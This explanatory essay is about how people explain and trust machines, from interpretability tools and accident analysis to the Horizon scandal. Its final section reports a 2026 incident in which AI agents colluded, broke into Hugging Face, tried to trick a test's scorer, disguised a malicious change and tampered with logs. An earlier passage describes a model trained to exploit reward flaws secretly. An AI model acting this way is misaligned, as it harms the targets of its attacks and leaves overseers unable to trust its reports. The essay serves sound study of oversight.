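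Tracing a graph also takes a trained person an hour or two, and longer with the follow-up tests. *ADAG* (2026) describes a way to label the groups automatically and applies it to the same question about Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model whose weights Meta has published. Many of the groups had sensible labels about other states and their capitals but hardly affected the answer. The model still gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent when the researchers altered a group labelled "western state capitals", whereas altering one labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 per cent. Someone who had only the labels could not have told which of these groups affected the answer.

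### Reading words from the middle of a model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces another method that does not require a replacement model. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. It gives the words that a model's activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

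Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of activations that the model passes on at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h(final, t′) the list in the last layer at the same or a later position t′. For each layer the lens is the average

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

taken over positions and over a thousand prompts. If raising one activation by 0.01 typically raises a number in the last layer by 0.02, the corresponding entry in the table is 2. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J(ℓ) and apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a score for every word or fragment in its vocabulary.

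Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else, Claude answered "6".

In a set of 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, swapping that step put the expected new answer first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both larger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the sequence of layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model still had to compute the answer, and that the swap did not insert it directly through some part of the pattern for "6" already contained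 in the pattern for "ant".

The researchers also tested whether different calculations use the same representation of a concept. For instance, they swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, the swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best with countries and poorly with number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

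Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the patterns that the lens picks out. These patterns never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but they affect its answers far more than this share suggests. The researchers built representations of intermediate steps without using the lens, then split each one into the part that lies in the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28 per cent, and this fell to 6 per cent when they also held the J-space part fixed.

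Yet a word that appears in the lens may not affect how the model performs a particular task. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the researchers asked Claude to name the language or to continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An analyst who noticed the word during the continuation and assumed it was guiding the model would have made the same mistake as someone who thinks the brightness-tuned transistors control the picture.

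The reverse mistake is to conclude that a model lacks some information because the lens doesn't show it. Claude can break a passage into lines of about the right width, which requires some record of each line's length, but no numbers appear in the lens as it does this. They appear if someone asks Claude for the length.

The lens has other limits. It works only for concepts that have a single word or fragment of their own, so "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate entries. It lists concepts without showing how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense, and most readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing of this kind or their method misses it.

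Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside scrutiny is important. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers. Anthropic was still revising its report at the time, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful criticism, but not an independent replication of the experiments.

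*MicroLens* (2026) comes closer to one. It applies the lens to the Dallas question in Gemma-3-4B, a small model whose weights Google has published. At the last word of the prompt, "Texas" appeared in layer 23 and "Austin" only in layer 26, the order one would expect if the model works out the state first. Swapping Texas for California at the word "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". In one variant, however, the swap only made it name a state, so the result depends on how the researcher carries out the swap.

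### What a passed check shows

All these researchers checked their interpretations by altering something inside the network and looking for the change they had predicted. An intervention like this is much better evidence than a correlation. But the "*Donkey Kong* transistor" also passes an intervention test, since damaging it stops *Donkey Kong*.

The Texas swap is stronger evidence because it produces a particular new answer. Many interventions would stop a model from saying "Austin", most of them revealing nothing about how it produced the word, but few would make it say "Sacramento" instead. As the interpretation predicted, suppressing the Dallas features also left the features that promote a capital almost unchanged, whereas crude damage would probably have affected both.

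Even so, the swap doesn't show that the Texas route is the only one, and the graph itself contains a shortcut. The swap also doesn't show that the model handles other questions about capitals in the same way, or confirm every connection in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the way they hold activations fixed during an intervention guarantees that some of its effects on other features will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

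A successful swap can also be misleading if it creates a route that the model does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A pattern of activations may combine one component that tracks a concept but does not affect the answer with another that could affect the answer but is normally dormant. When a researcher swaps the whole pattern, the dormant component produces the predicted answer, and she wrongly credits the component that tracks the concept. This is like testing whether a wall switch controls a lamp by running a new wire between them. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion would also classify some good explanations as illusions. Both sides could accept that a researcher should check whether the altered components vary in ordinary use.

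The labels need to be tested separately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a related feature-extraction method to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic scores for the features' interpretability were similar to those for trained networks. A clearly labeled feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned to do.

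Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings people already know. Researchers have since begun to do this with language models. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues published *Tracr*, a tool that translates a short human-written program directly into the weights of a network. Researchers can then analyse the network and check their account against the program. However, these networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on Claude.

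Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret from users. The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem, and never showed them for a comparison model without the secret. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among the top 25 entries in each layer, alongside ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and realise that they mattered.

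## What kinds of explanation remain possible

An investigator who cannot follow everything a machine did can often still explain part of it. Whether that part is enough depends on what someone means by "Why did it do that?" The question can ask for at least four things. The table gives them for the washing machine whose door stayed locked, and for an applicant with two points at the lender that requires three:

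| What the question asks for | The locked door | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose served | To keep water off the floor | To avoid lending to people who won't repay |
| The rule followed | Keep the door locked while the stored value is "full" | Refuse anyone with fewer than three points |
| The physical cause | A pinched hose kept the pressure on the sensor high | Electrical signals in the lender's computer |
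| A change that would have prevented it | More careful assembly of the hose | Another year in the same job |

All four answers can be true at once, and which of them is useful depends on who is asking. The applicant wants to know what she could change. That question has two correct answers, because either of the two points she lacks would have got her the loan. She already supposes that the lender wants its money back, and she can do nothing with a description of electrical signals. The repairer in the kitchen needs the physical cause, because a working machine has the same purpose and the same rule.

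With a language model, the rule is the hard part. Nobody wrote one, and circuit tracing recovers only fragments of what training produced.

### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance works from the program and assumes that every part does its job. An opponent who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that has information about the board and wants to win, and predicts its move by looking for the best one available to it. Dennett claimed only that people can predict the computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them.

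A person predicting a machine has less to calculate if she assumes more about it. Dennett thought someone could in principle predict a chess computer's move by tracing energy through all its circuits, but that this would be enormous and pointless work. Even the design stance was becoming impractical in 1971, because the best chess computers had grown too complex for their own designers to predict that way. An opponent did better to work out the computer's strongest move and expect that, though this fails whenever the program has a weakness.

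The design stance is convenient because it assumes that a machine's parts work as designed, which is false when the machine malfunctions. Dennett therefore held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, unless someone designed the machine to break down. His examples are easy cases, such as a computer that is standing in flood water or isn't plugged in. A single altered digit in a memory chip is also a physical fault, but finding it may require the tracing that the other stances let an investigator avoid.

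A good design can still narrow a repairer's search. Dennett points out that one can describe the same computer in terms of strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors. The repairer can test each multiplier as a whole, find the one that gives wrong products, and study the physics of that one alone. This works badly when every part passes its own test and the fault is in how the parts interact.

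Dennett's claim also holds only for breakdowns, and many failures don't involve one. The counter in the Therac-25 returned to zero as its program required, and a careful reader of the actual code could have predicted the skipped safety check without any physics. Only a prediction based on what the programmers had meant to write would have been wrong.

When a language model gives a bad answer, the chips have usually multiplied and added correctly, so nothing has broken down. But the design stance is hardly available. Dennett remarks that a diagram isn't a design if it carries no information about the functions of the parts, and by that standard a complete list of a model's weights is only a diagram. Users fall back on the intentional stance and say, for example, that the model thought they meant a different file. This is often a good way to predict what the model will do next, but it doesn't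 help an engineer decide which weights to change.

### How it could have happened and how it did

Someone can explain one link in a chain of causes without being able to explain the link before it. Investigators know why the Qantas airliner dived in 2008, but not why its sensor data were wrong.

When investigators can't establish every link in a causal chain, they can often still describe how the event might have happened. The philosopher William Dray drew attention to such "how-possibly" explanations in 1957, and later philosophers contrasted them with "how-actually" explanations, which describe what actually happened. A possible mechanism is enough to answer someone who thinks the event could not have happened. AECL told the hospital in Tyler that the Therac-25 could not have given an overdose, and one workable mechanism would have refuted that. Designers can also guard against a possible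 mechanism even if it has never caused an accident.

To show how a failure did happen, an investigator also needs evidence that the proposed mechanism was at work on that occasion and that other possible causes were not. Suppose the repairer unplugs the washing machine, straightens a kink in the hose and plugs the machine back in, and the door opens. The kink could have caused the trouble, but unplugging the machine also wiped its memory, which might have cleared a false value from another source. She would have better evidence if she put the kink back, ran another wash and found the door locked again. Similarly, AECL redesigned part of the Therac-25 knowing only that a faulty switch there could have caused the overdose in Hamilton.

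### The dispute over root causes

Many organisations expect an investigation to end with a root cause. *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) quotes a guide for investigators that defines this as "an initiating event or failing from which all other causes or failings spring". According to the guide, root causes are generally failings of management, planning or organisation, while the immediate cause is the most obvious reason for the event and underlying causes are less obvious. For the locked door, the immediate cause might be the false value in memory, the underlying cause the pinched hose, and the root cause the way the factory trained its assemblers.

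Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago with an interest in patient safety, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. He reasoned that a complex system fails openly only when several faults combine. Each fault is necessary for the accident but cannot produce it alone, so no single fault is the cause. Cook thought that people who name one are responding to a social and cultural need to blame, not to a technical understanding of failure.

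Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, has a related objection to causal chains. Leveson (2004) accepts that they work well for losses caused by physical component failures, but argues that an investigator's model of accidents also filters the evidence she collects. If she is looking for a sequence of events, she may leave out a standing condition such as pressure to finish on time. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, teaching slides on her method of accident analysis, warns that a root cause gives people an illusion of control, and that they fix a symptom but not the process that produced it, then have the same accident again.

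Cook's premises, however, allow an investigator to choose a cause. If every contributing fault was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident. The investigator can reasonably pick the fault that is easiest to remove and call it the cause for the purpose of prevention, provided she doesn't claim it was the only one.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* takes an example from Leveson's work. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died while coupling trains, and managers blamed the workers' own errors. Then the government outlawed coupling by hand, and the death rate fell. Tired men working between moving wagons probably did make mistakes, but a law could change the method of coupling much more easily than it could stop people from making mistakes.

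The managers had also picked one cause out of several, one that put no burden on them. Their choice was worse because acting on it did not stop the deaths. Even a well-chosen cause may explain only one of the ways a failure can happen. If AECL had perfectly repaired the mistake that caused the overdoses in Tyler, the counter would still have caused the one in Yakima. Cook's objection is therefore a good reason to keep looking after finding one cause, but not a reason to refuse to name any.

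### Trust without an explanation

Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a machine may not need any of the four answers. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation even though they cannot follow it. They call their position computational reliabilism, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If justification required someone to check every step of a long simulation, nobody would be justified in believing the results.
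2. Justification doesn't require it. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
3. A simulation can be a reliable process. A scientist who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is then justified in believing it.
4. Scientists who call a simulation reliable must have reasons for doing so. Goldman's theory does not demand this, but without it Durán and Formanek could not account for the effort that scientists put into testing their programs.

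Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to trust a program's results. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, see whether different models agree, look at how well the same techniques have worked before, and ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion a weak source by itself, but they think climate scientists have to rely on it because they have little data for comparison.

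Agreement between models can support one belief more strongly than another. Durán and Formanek use the example of Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the map into cells connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second it reached 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about the timing than about the size. Both began from the same initial conditions, so a mistake in those would have affected both.

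The fourth step starts a regress, since the reasons for calling a simulation reliable must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this ends. A more practical problem is that a good record only supports expecting a process to work in similar situations, and it can be hard to tell whether a new situation is similar.

Engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. About 37 seconds after Ariane 5's first launch in 1996, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself. Its horizontal velocity had produced a number too large for the 16 bits the program allowed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the case to illustrate Paul Humphreys's objection that an error can be so serious that people should stop calling a program reliable, even if the error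 is too rare to make much difference to the success rate.

A neural network may also be accurate because of features in its data that will be missing elsewhere. Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes "shortcuts", in which a network achieves high accuracy by using irrelevant features of its data. For instance, it might recognise cancer from non-medical information that someone accidentally left in the images. Its accuracy would then be little evidence of how it will perform at a hospital whose images lack that information.

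Durán replies that reliability depends on conditions. If engineers tested a face recognition system on uncovered faces and people then start wearing masks, its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the engineers adapt the system. The users needn't conclude that the system was never reliable, just as someone can distrust her eyesight in fog without distrusting it on a clear day.

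This rule is sensible when people notice that conditions have changed. A mask is an easy change to see, but the engineers did not notice the problem with Ariane 5 before the launch. Durán hopes that wider scrutiny will catch conditions that designers overlook. His example is NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. He concedes that his conditions will probably not cover every case.

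Durán also proposes running a program at least twice under similar conditions after a serious error. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic rather than bad luck. But an error that does not recur may still be systematic. AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54, although the mistake was in the program.

### Explaining a model with a simpler one

When people want a reason for a particular output, engineers often construct one afterwards. A popular method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. Suppose a network has classified a photograph as showing a wolf. LIME hides different parts of the photograph, records how the network's answer changes for each altered copy, and fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight. The parts with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The formula only has to approximate the network's answers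 on photographs similar to the original.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that courts, banks and hospitals should not depend on explanations of this kind. If a simple model matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so the simple model must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and the person affected can't tell which group her case belongs to.

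The simple model can also match the network's decisions while relying on different factors. Suppose a network refuses loans to people in certain postcodes. Because people there tend to be poorer, a simple model can reproduce most of its decisions from income. An applicant who believes this explanation and earns more will still be refused, because their postcode has not changed. Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, quotes a similar worry from Kathleen Creel that LIME can give doctors a rationale for a diagnosis, but the diagnostic system did not already contain that rationale in a form that people could understand.

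Rudin recommends starting with a model that people can read. She points to a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS did. Her argument is persuasive wherever a readable model exists, but nobody has one that can do what a language model does.

An explanation can leave things out without being false. Beisbart notes that Humphreys himself thought people could sometimes understand more by ignoring details. Durán and Formanek adopt a definition of validation in which scientists judge a model's accuracy relative to its intended use, and it seems fair to judge a model built for explanation in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted it before they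 saw LIME's explanations and only 3 did afterwards. The explanations left out almost everything else about the network, but they exposed this flaw by highlighting the snow.

A lender can also test an explanation before giving it to anyone. If the simple model implies that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, the lender can change the income on her application and run it through the original network. If the decision changes, the lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have made a difference, even if the simple model is wrong in other ways. If the decision stays the same, the lender has caught the mistake before she acts on it. People can run the same check when a language model explains its own answer.

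## Who is best placed to report a machine's states

A language model that explains its own answer is giving evidence about itself. At a Royal Society meeting in London in April 1994, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas raised the question of how far to trust such evidence. Lucas, who had long argued that human minds are not machines, claimed that people would have to be ready to take a truly conscious robot's word for what was going on inside it. In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett (1994) replied that people might well find themselves in this position with Cog, a robot he was helping to build at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

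### Cog and its monitors

Cog was a robot about the size of an adult, with two arms and video cameras for eyes, bolted to a stand at the hips. Its "brain" was 64 small computers, each roughly equivalent to an Apple Macintosh II with a megabyte of memory. The team, led by Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, had a bank of screens that could show the picture from each camera and the activity of any processor, and they could record everything as it happened. Dennett compared this to having an electrode permanently implanted in every neuron.

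He nevertheless thought that Cog's own statements might become a more trustworthy guide to what was going on inside it, for these reasons:

1. At the outset, even Cog's designers will find the readings almost as hard to interpret as brain scans.
2. Cog will redesign itself as much as possible, so its designers' knowledge of the original design will apply less and less.
3. The designers will therefore probably lose the authority that people usually have over things they made.
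4. If Cog learns to converse well, it could rival both the monitors and the theorists who read them when people want to know what it is doing or feeling, and for what reason.

This argument doesn't require Cog to be conscious. Lucas had said that we must be prepared to believe a conscious robot, which doesn't imply that a talking robot is conscious. In *Consciousness Without Language*, one of his Gifford lectures, he argued that being conscious and using language are different things. Dennett's reasons are the kind that might lead anyone to prefer one instrument or expert to another, and we can judge them the same way.

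Dennett was right that complete readings can be hard to interpret, as Jonas and Kording later found with a much simpler chip. But observers could use them to answer some questions about Cog easily, and others hardly at all. After the talk, someone asked whether outside observers could identify Cog's internal symbols. "Certainly," Dennett replied, because anyone monitoring the part that tracked faces could see a data structure following the face. He also acknowledged that the observers' authority might grow as they came to understand their models better.

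Designers are less well placed to report a machine's states when the machine redesigns itself. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's rule that it is much easier to deduce a machine's behaviour from insides you have built than to deduce the insides from the behaviour. Designers lose this advantage for whatever the machine learns for itself. But learning can also change the machine's reports. Dennett imagines a team that sets Cog up to say "it's green" when it is in a state called alpha. After some learning, Cog says "it's green" in a state that only resembles alpha. Dennett thinks the words might now mean something different, and that Cog's statements could become increasingly important for understanding it. The statements could equally have become less accurate, and Cog might have no way to tell.

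The designers would also keep some authority, because self-redesign undermines their claim to know what Cog is doing more than their claim to know what it is supposed to do. Dennett mentions three large red emergency buttons near the robot. If Cog learned to ignore them, that would be a failure regardless of what Cog said about it.

### From ignorance to knowledge

Even if the designers knew nothing about Cog's present state, it would not follow that Cog knew anything about it. An old washing machine doesn't become an authority on itself when the last repairer who understands it retires. Dennett wrote that Cog might thrust itself into the "epistemological vacuum" that its designers had left, but it could also be that neither Cog nor anyone else would know its state.

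Cog's observers could record the activity of every processor, so Cog would not have had more information than they did. Any advantage it had in reporting its states would have to come from interpreting that activity and describing it in a short, true sentence. To do this, it would need some part whose output depended on the state being reported, and words that matched that state.

A machine can easily lack such a part. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett recalls a videotape of robots Maja Mataric had built, moving through her laboratory together. Mataric remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." The robots flocked without explicitly representing the flock. Even if one had been able to talk, it could not have reported that it was flocking, although any visitor could have seen it.

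Dennett suggested that a robot might come to know its own states partly by learning to talk, as he thought infants do. Infants babble and comment on themselves while only half understanding what they say, and he proposed that this is how they learn to label some of their brain's internal representations and then to manipulate them. He admitted that this idea was contentious and needed much more investigation.

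If it worked, the trainers would still have to check the labels. They could teach the robot to report that its left arm was hot and check the reports against a thermometer. After many correct reports, it would be reasonable to trust the next one, just as people trust a thermometer at temperatures between the ones they tested. A report such as "I turned away because the light was too bright" is harder to check, because the trainers would have to change the light and see whether the robot still turned away. They would need these outside methods to establish that the robot's reports were reliable, and they could trust the reports most on questions like those they had already checked. This is compatible with Dennett's conclusion that Cog might rival its monitors, but it doesn't suggest that anyone could safely do without the monitors.

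Nobody tested the prediction on Cog. In December 1995 Dennett still described its eyes as "unseeing", and the team only hoped to give it language. The project ended in the early 2000s without a robot that could hold the kind of conversation he had in mind. He had predicted only what would happen if Cog reached that stage, so its failure to reach it doesn't prove him wrong.

### A machine that reports its own state

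It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to know its own state. Putnam (1975) argues in *Minds and machines*, first published in 1960, that the traditional puzzles about mind and body arise for any computing system that can answer questions about its own structure. One of these puzzles concerns privacy. It makes sense to ask how a woman knows that Smith is in pain, but odd to ask how she knows that she is in pain herself.

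Putnam found the same difference in a machine. Suppose a machine T has a table of rules that makes it print "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. T does not need to measure anything or weigh evidence to do this, since being in state A is enough to make it print the sentence. An outside observer may have to experiment. The state of Moore's four-state machine was hard to identify because three of the four states displayed the same output. If each state had displayed its own number, the investigator could have read the state from the output.

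However, an engineer with a voltmeter might well be better placed than T to report on the parts that realise the state, such as a particular switch. To report whether the switch is on, T would need something like a sensor, and the sensor could be wrong.

T's report is reliable because Putnam stipulated that the machine follows its table. In a real machine, a fault can make the report wrong, as when the Therac-25's screen indicated too little radiation after an enormous overdose, or when the Qantas sensor unit's built-in tests missed its false readings. In a machine that learns, perhaps nobody wrote the rule that connects its reports to its states.

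Richard Rorty replied to Putnam in *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (1972, reprinted 2014). He doubted that comparisons with machine states could clarify what a mental state is. Rorty had argued elsewhere that reports of our own thoughts are special because they are incorrigible, by which he meant that people accept no procedure for overruling them. Dennett thought Cog might acquire "a sort of limited incorrigibility" by becoming the primary source of information about its own states. In Rorty's sense, though, incorrigibility depends on what people accept, so an incorrigible report could still be false. Cog's reports would not be incorrigible as long as its builders were willing to overrule them with a reading from the monitors.

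### What people know about themselves

Privileged access is a weaker notion. Someone has it if she can know her own states in a way that an outside observer with the same external evidence cannot. A woman with a headache knows she has one without watching her own behaviour, while her doctor has to ask her or infer it. Privileged access can be fallible, and a person may have it to only some of her states.

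Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people generally lack direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the far-right pair and only 12 per cent the far-left pair. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked whether position might have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

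In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, such hints doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

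People who explain their own behaviour wrongly may still have privileged access, because an outsider might have done even worse. Nisbett and Wilson therefore also compared people's explanations with those of observers. Students read a job applicant's file, judged her, and said how much facts such as her looks had influenced them. Other students, who had not seen the file, guessed how much such facts would influence someone. The two groups gave very similar answers, and for most of the judgments neither group's answers matched the measured influences. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using the same common beliefs about causes that a stranger would use.

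Critics, notably Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study demanded too much of the participants. The effect of position appears only when someone compares many shoppers' choices, and each shopper had made only one. A shopper might also have examined the stockings from left to right and truthfully reported that the last pair seemed softest. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that people never know why they act. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know their current sensations, what they are attending to and what they plan to do. It seems wise to separate these questions for machines too, and ask both whether a machine can report what state it is in and whether it can report why it did something.

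### Four witnesses

Privileged access is only part of what makes a good witness. Someone deciding whom to believe about a machine would also want to know who has the skill to interpret it, who benefits from a particular answer, and who would notice if that answer were false.

| Witness | Access | Skill | Incentive | Chance of being checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and owners | Usually the code, the records and the machine | Know the design and its past faults | May lose money or reputation if the machine is to blame | Low if they control the records |
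| Users | Inputs, outputs and the circumstances of use | Know how it normally behaves, but seldom why | May want to hide their own mistakes | High, since owners can compare their accounts with the records |
| Independent investigators | Whatever the owner or the law gives them | Often expert, but new to this machine | Less at stake, though they may want to be invited back | Good if others can see the evidence |
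| The machine | Whatever its reporting mechanism depends on | Varies with its design and training | None in a simple machine, but training may reward pleasing answers | Good only where someone can test its reports |

No witness is best by every criterion. With the Therac-25, for example, the manufacturer and the hospital each had evidence that the other lacked. Witnesses can correct one another if each one's account is considered. The danger is greatest when the witness with the most access to the machine is also the hardest to check.

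### The Post Office's word against its branches

That happened in Britain with Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Many branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them answerable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, a sub-postmaster might know she had taken nothing but be unable to say what had gone wrong. The Post Office insisted the system was robust. Between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted about 700 people, relying largely on Horizon's figures.

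English law helped the Post Office. Until 2000, a party who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule because it was burdensome and did little to expose errors. Parliament repealed it, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. This presumption is sensible for a machine whose errors are obvious, because proving in every trial that a computer works would be slow, expensive and usually pointless.

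But a defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults. In 2010 they discussed a fault that could make a branch's screen show balanced accounts when the central records did not balance. A note of their meeting recorded the worry that disclosing the fault might affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

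By then 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, had taken the Post Office to the High Court. Experts for both sides examined Fujitsu's internal records of errors, which individual defendants had not been able to do. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's denials, which he compared to maintaining that the earth is flat. He ruled that faults in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls and had done so, that the original version had not been remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

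The sub-postmasters knew they had not taken the money. Although they had no special insight into Horizon's internal state, their knowledge was good evidence that something inside it might be wrong. The courts gave this evidence too little weight because Horizon's records and its owner's assurances agreed. But the owner relied largely on those records, so its assurances added little independent support.

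In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer experts, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its owner manages them. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, and suggested that any change should not cover routine digital material such as text messages. The presumption was still in force at the start of 2026.

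### Inferring a motive from recorded reasoning

Independent investigators faced a different problem in the summer of 2026, when they had a great deal of text from the machines themselves. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment from the company, to investigate what the agents had been trying to achieve.

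According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This motive can be understood in terms of Dennett's intentional stance, as a goal that makes sense of what the agents did, whether or not they really wanted anything.

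The agents' recorded reasoning and their actions both support METR's conclusion. In their reasoning, they discussed the scorer and how to get past it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, reports that they developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. Since they already had a way to produce the answers, they had little reason to steal them. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong added that the test's published scoring code penalises answers reached by an unintended route, which would explain the agents' concern. The agents' stated reasons help to explain their behaviour, unlike those of the shoppers, which did not explain why so many chose the pair of stockings on the right.

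The conclusion describes a general pattern and need not hold for every agent. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

The investigators could not read all the records themselves in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific instances of lying in its analysis but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, as saying that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

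One agent, for example, submitted a malicious change with an innocuous description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make the deception clear. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. This bias is serious in an inquiry into motives, since an analyst that accepts an agent's justification may miss its actual aim.

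The records were not entirely trustworthy either. Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company's blog, reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. METR also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by people. The recorded reasoning is weaker evidence for this than for their interest in the scorer, because an agent that wanted to hide something from people would have had reason not to write it down.

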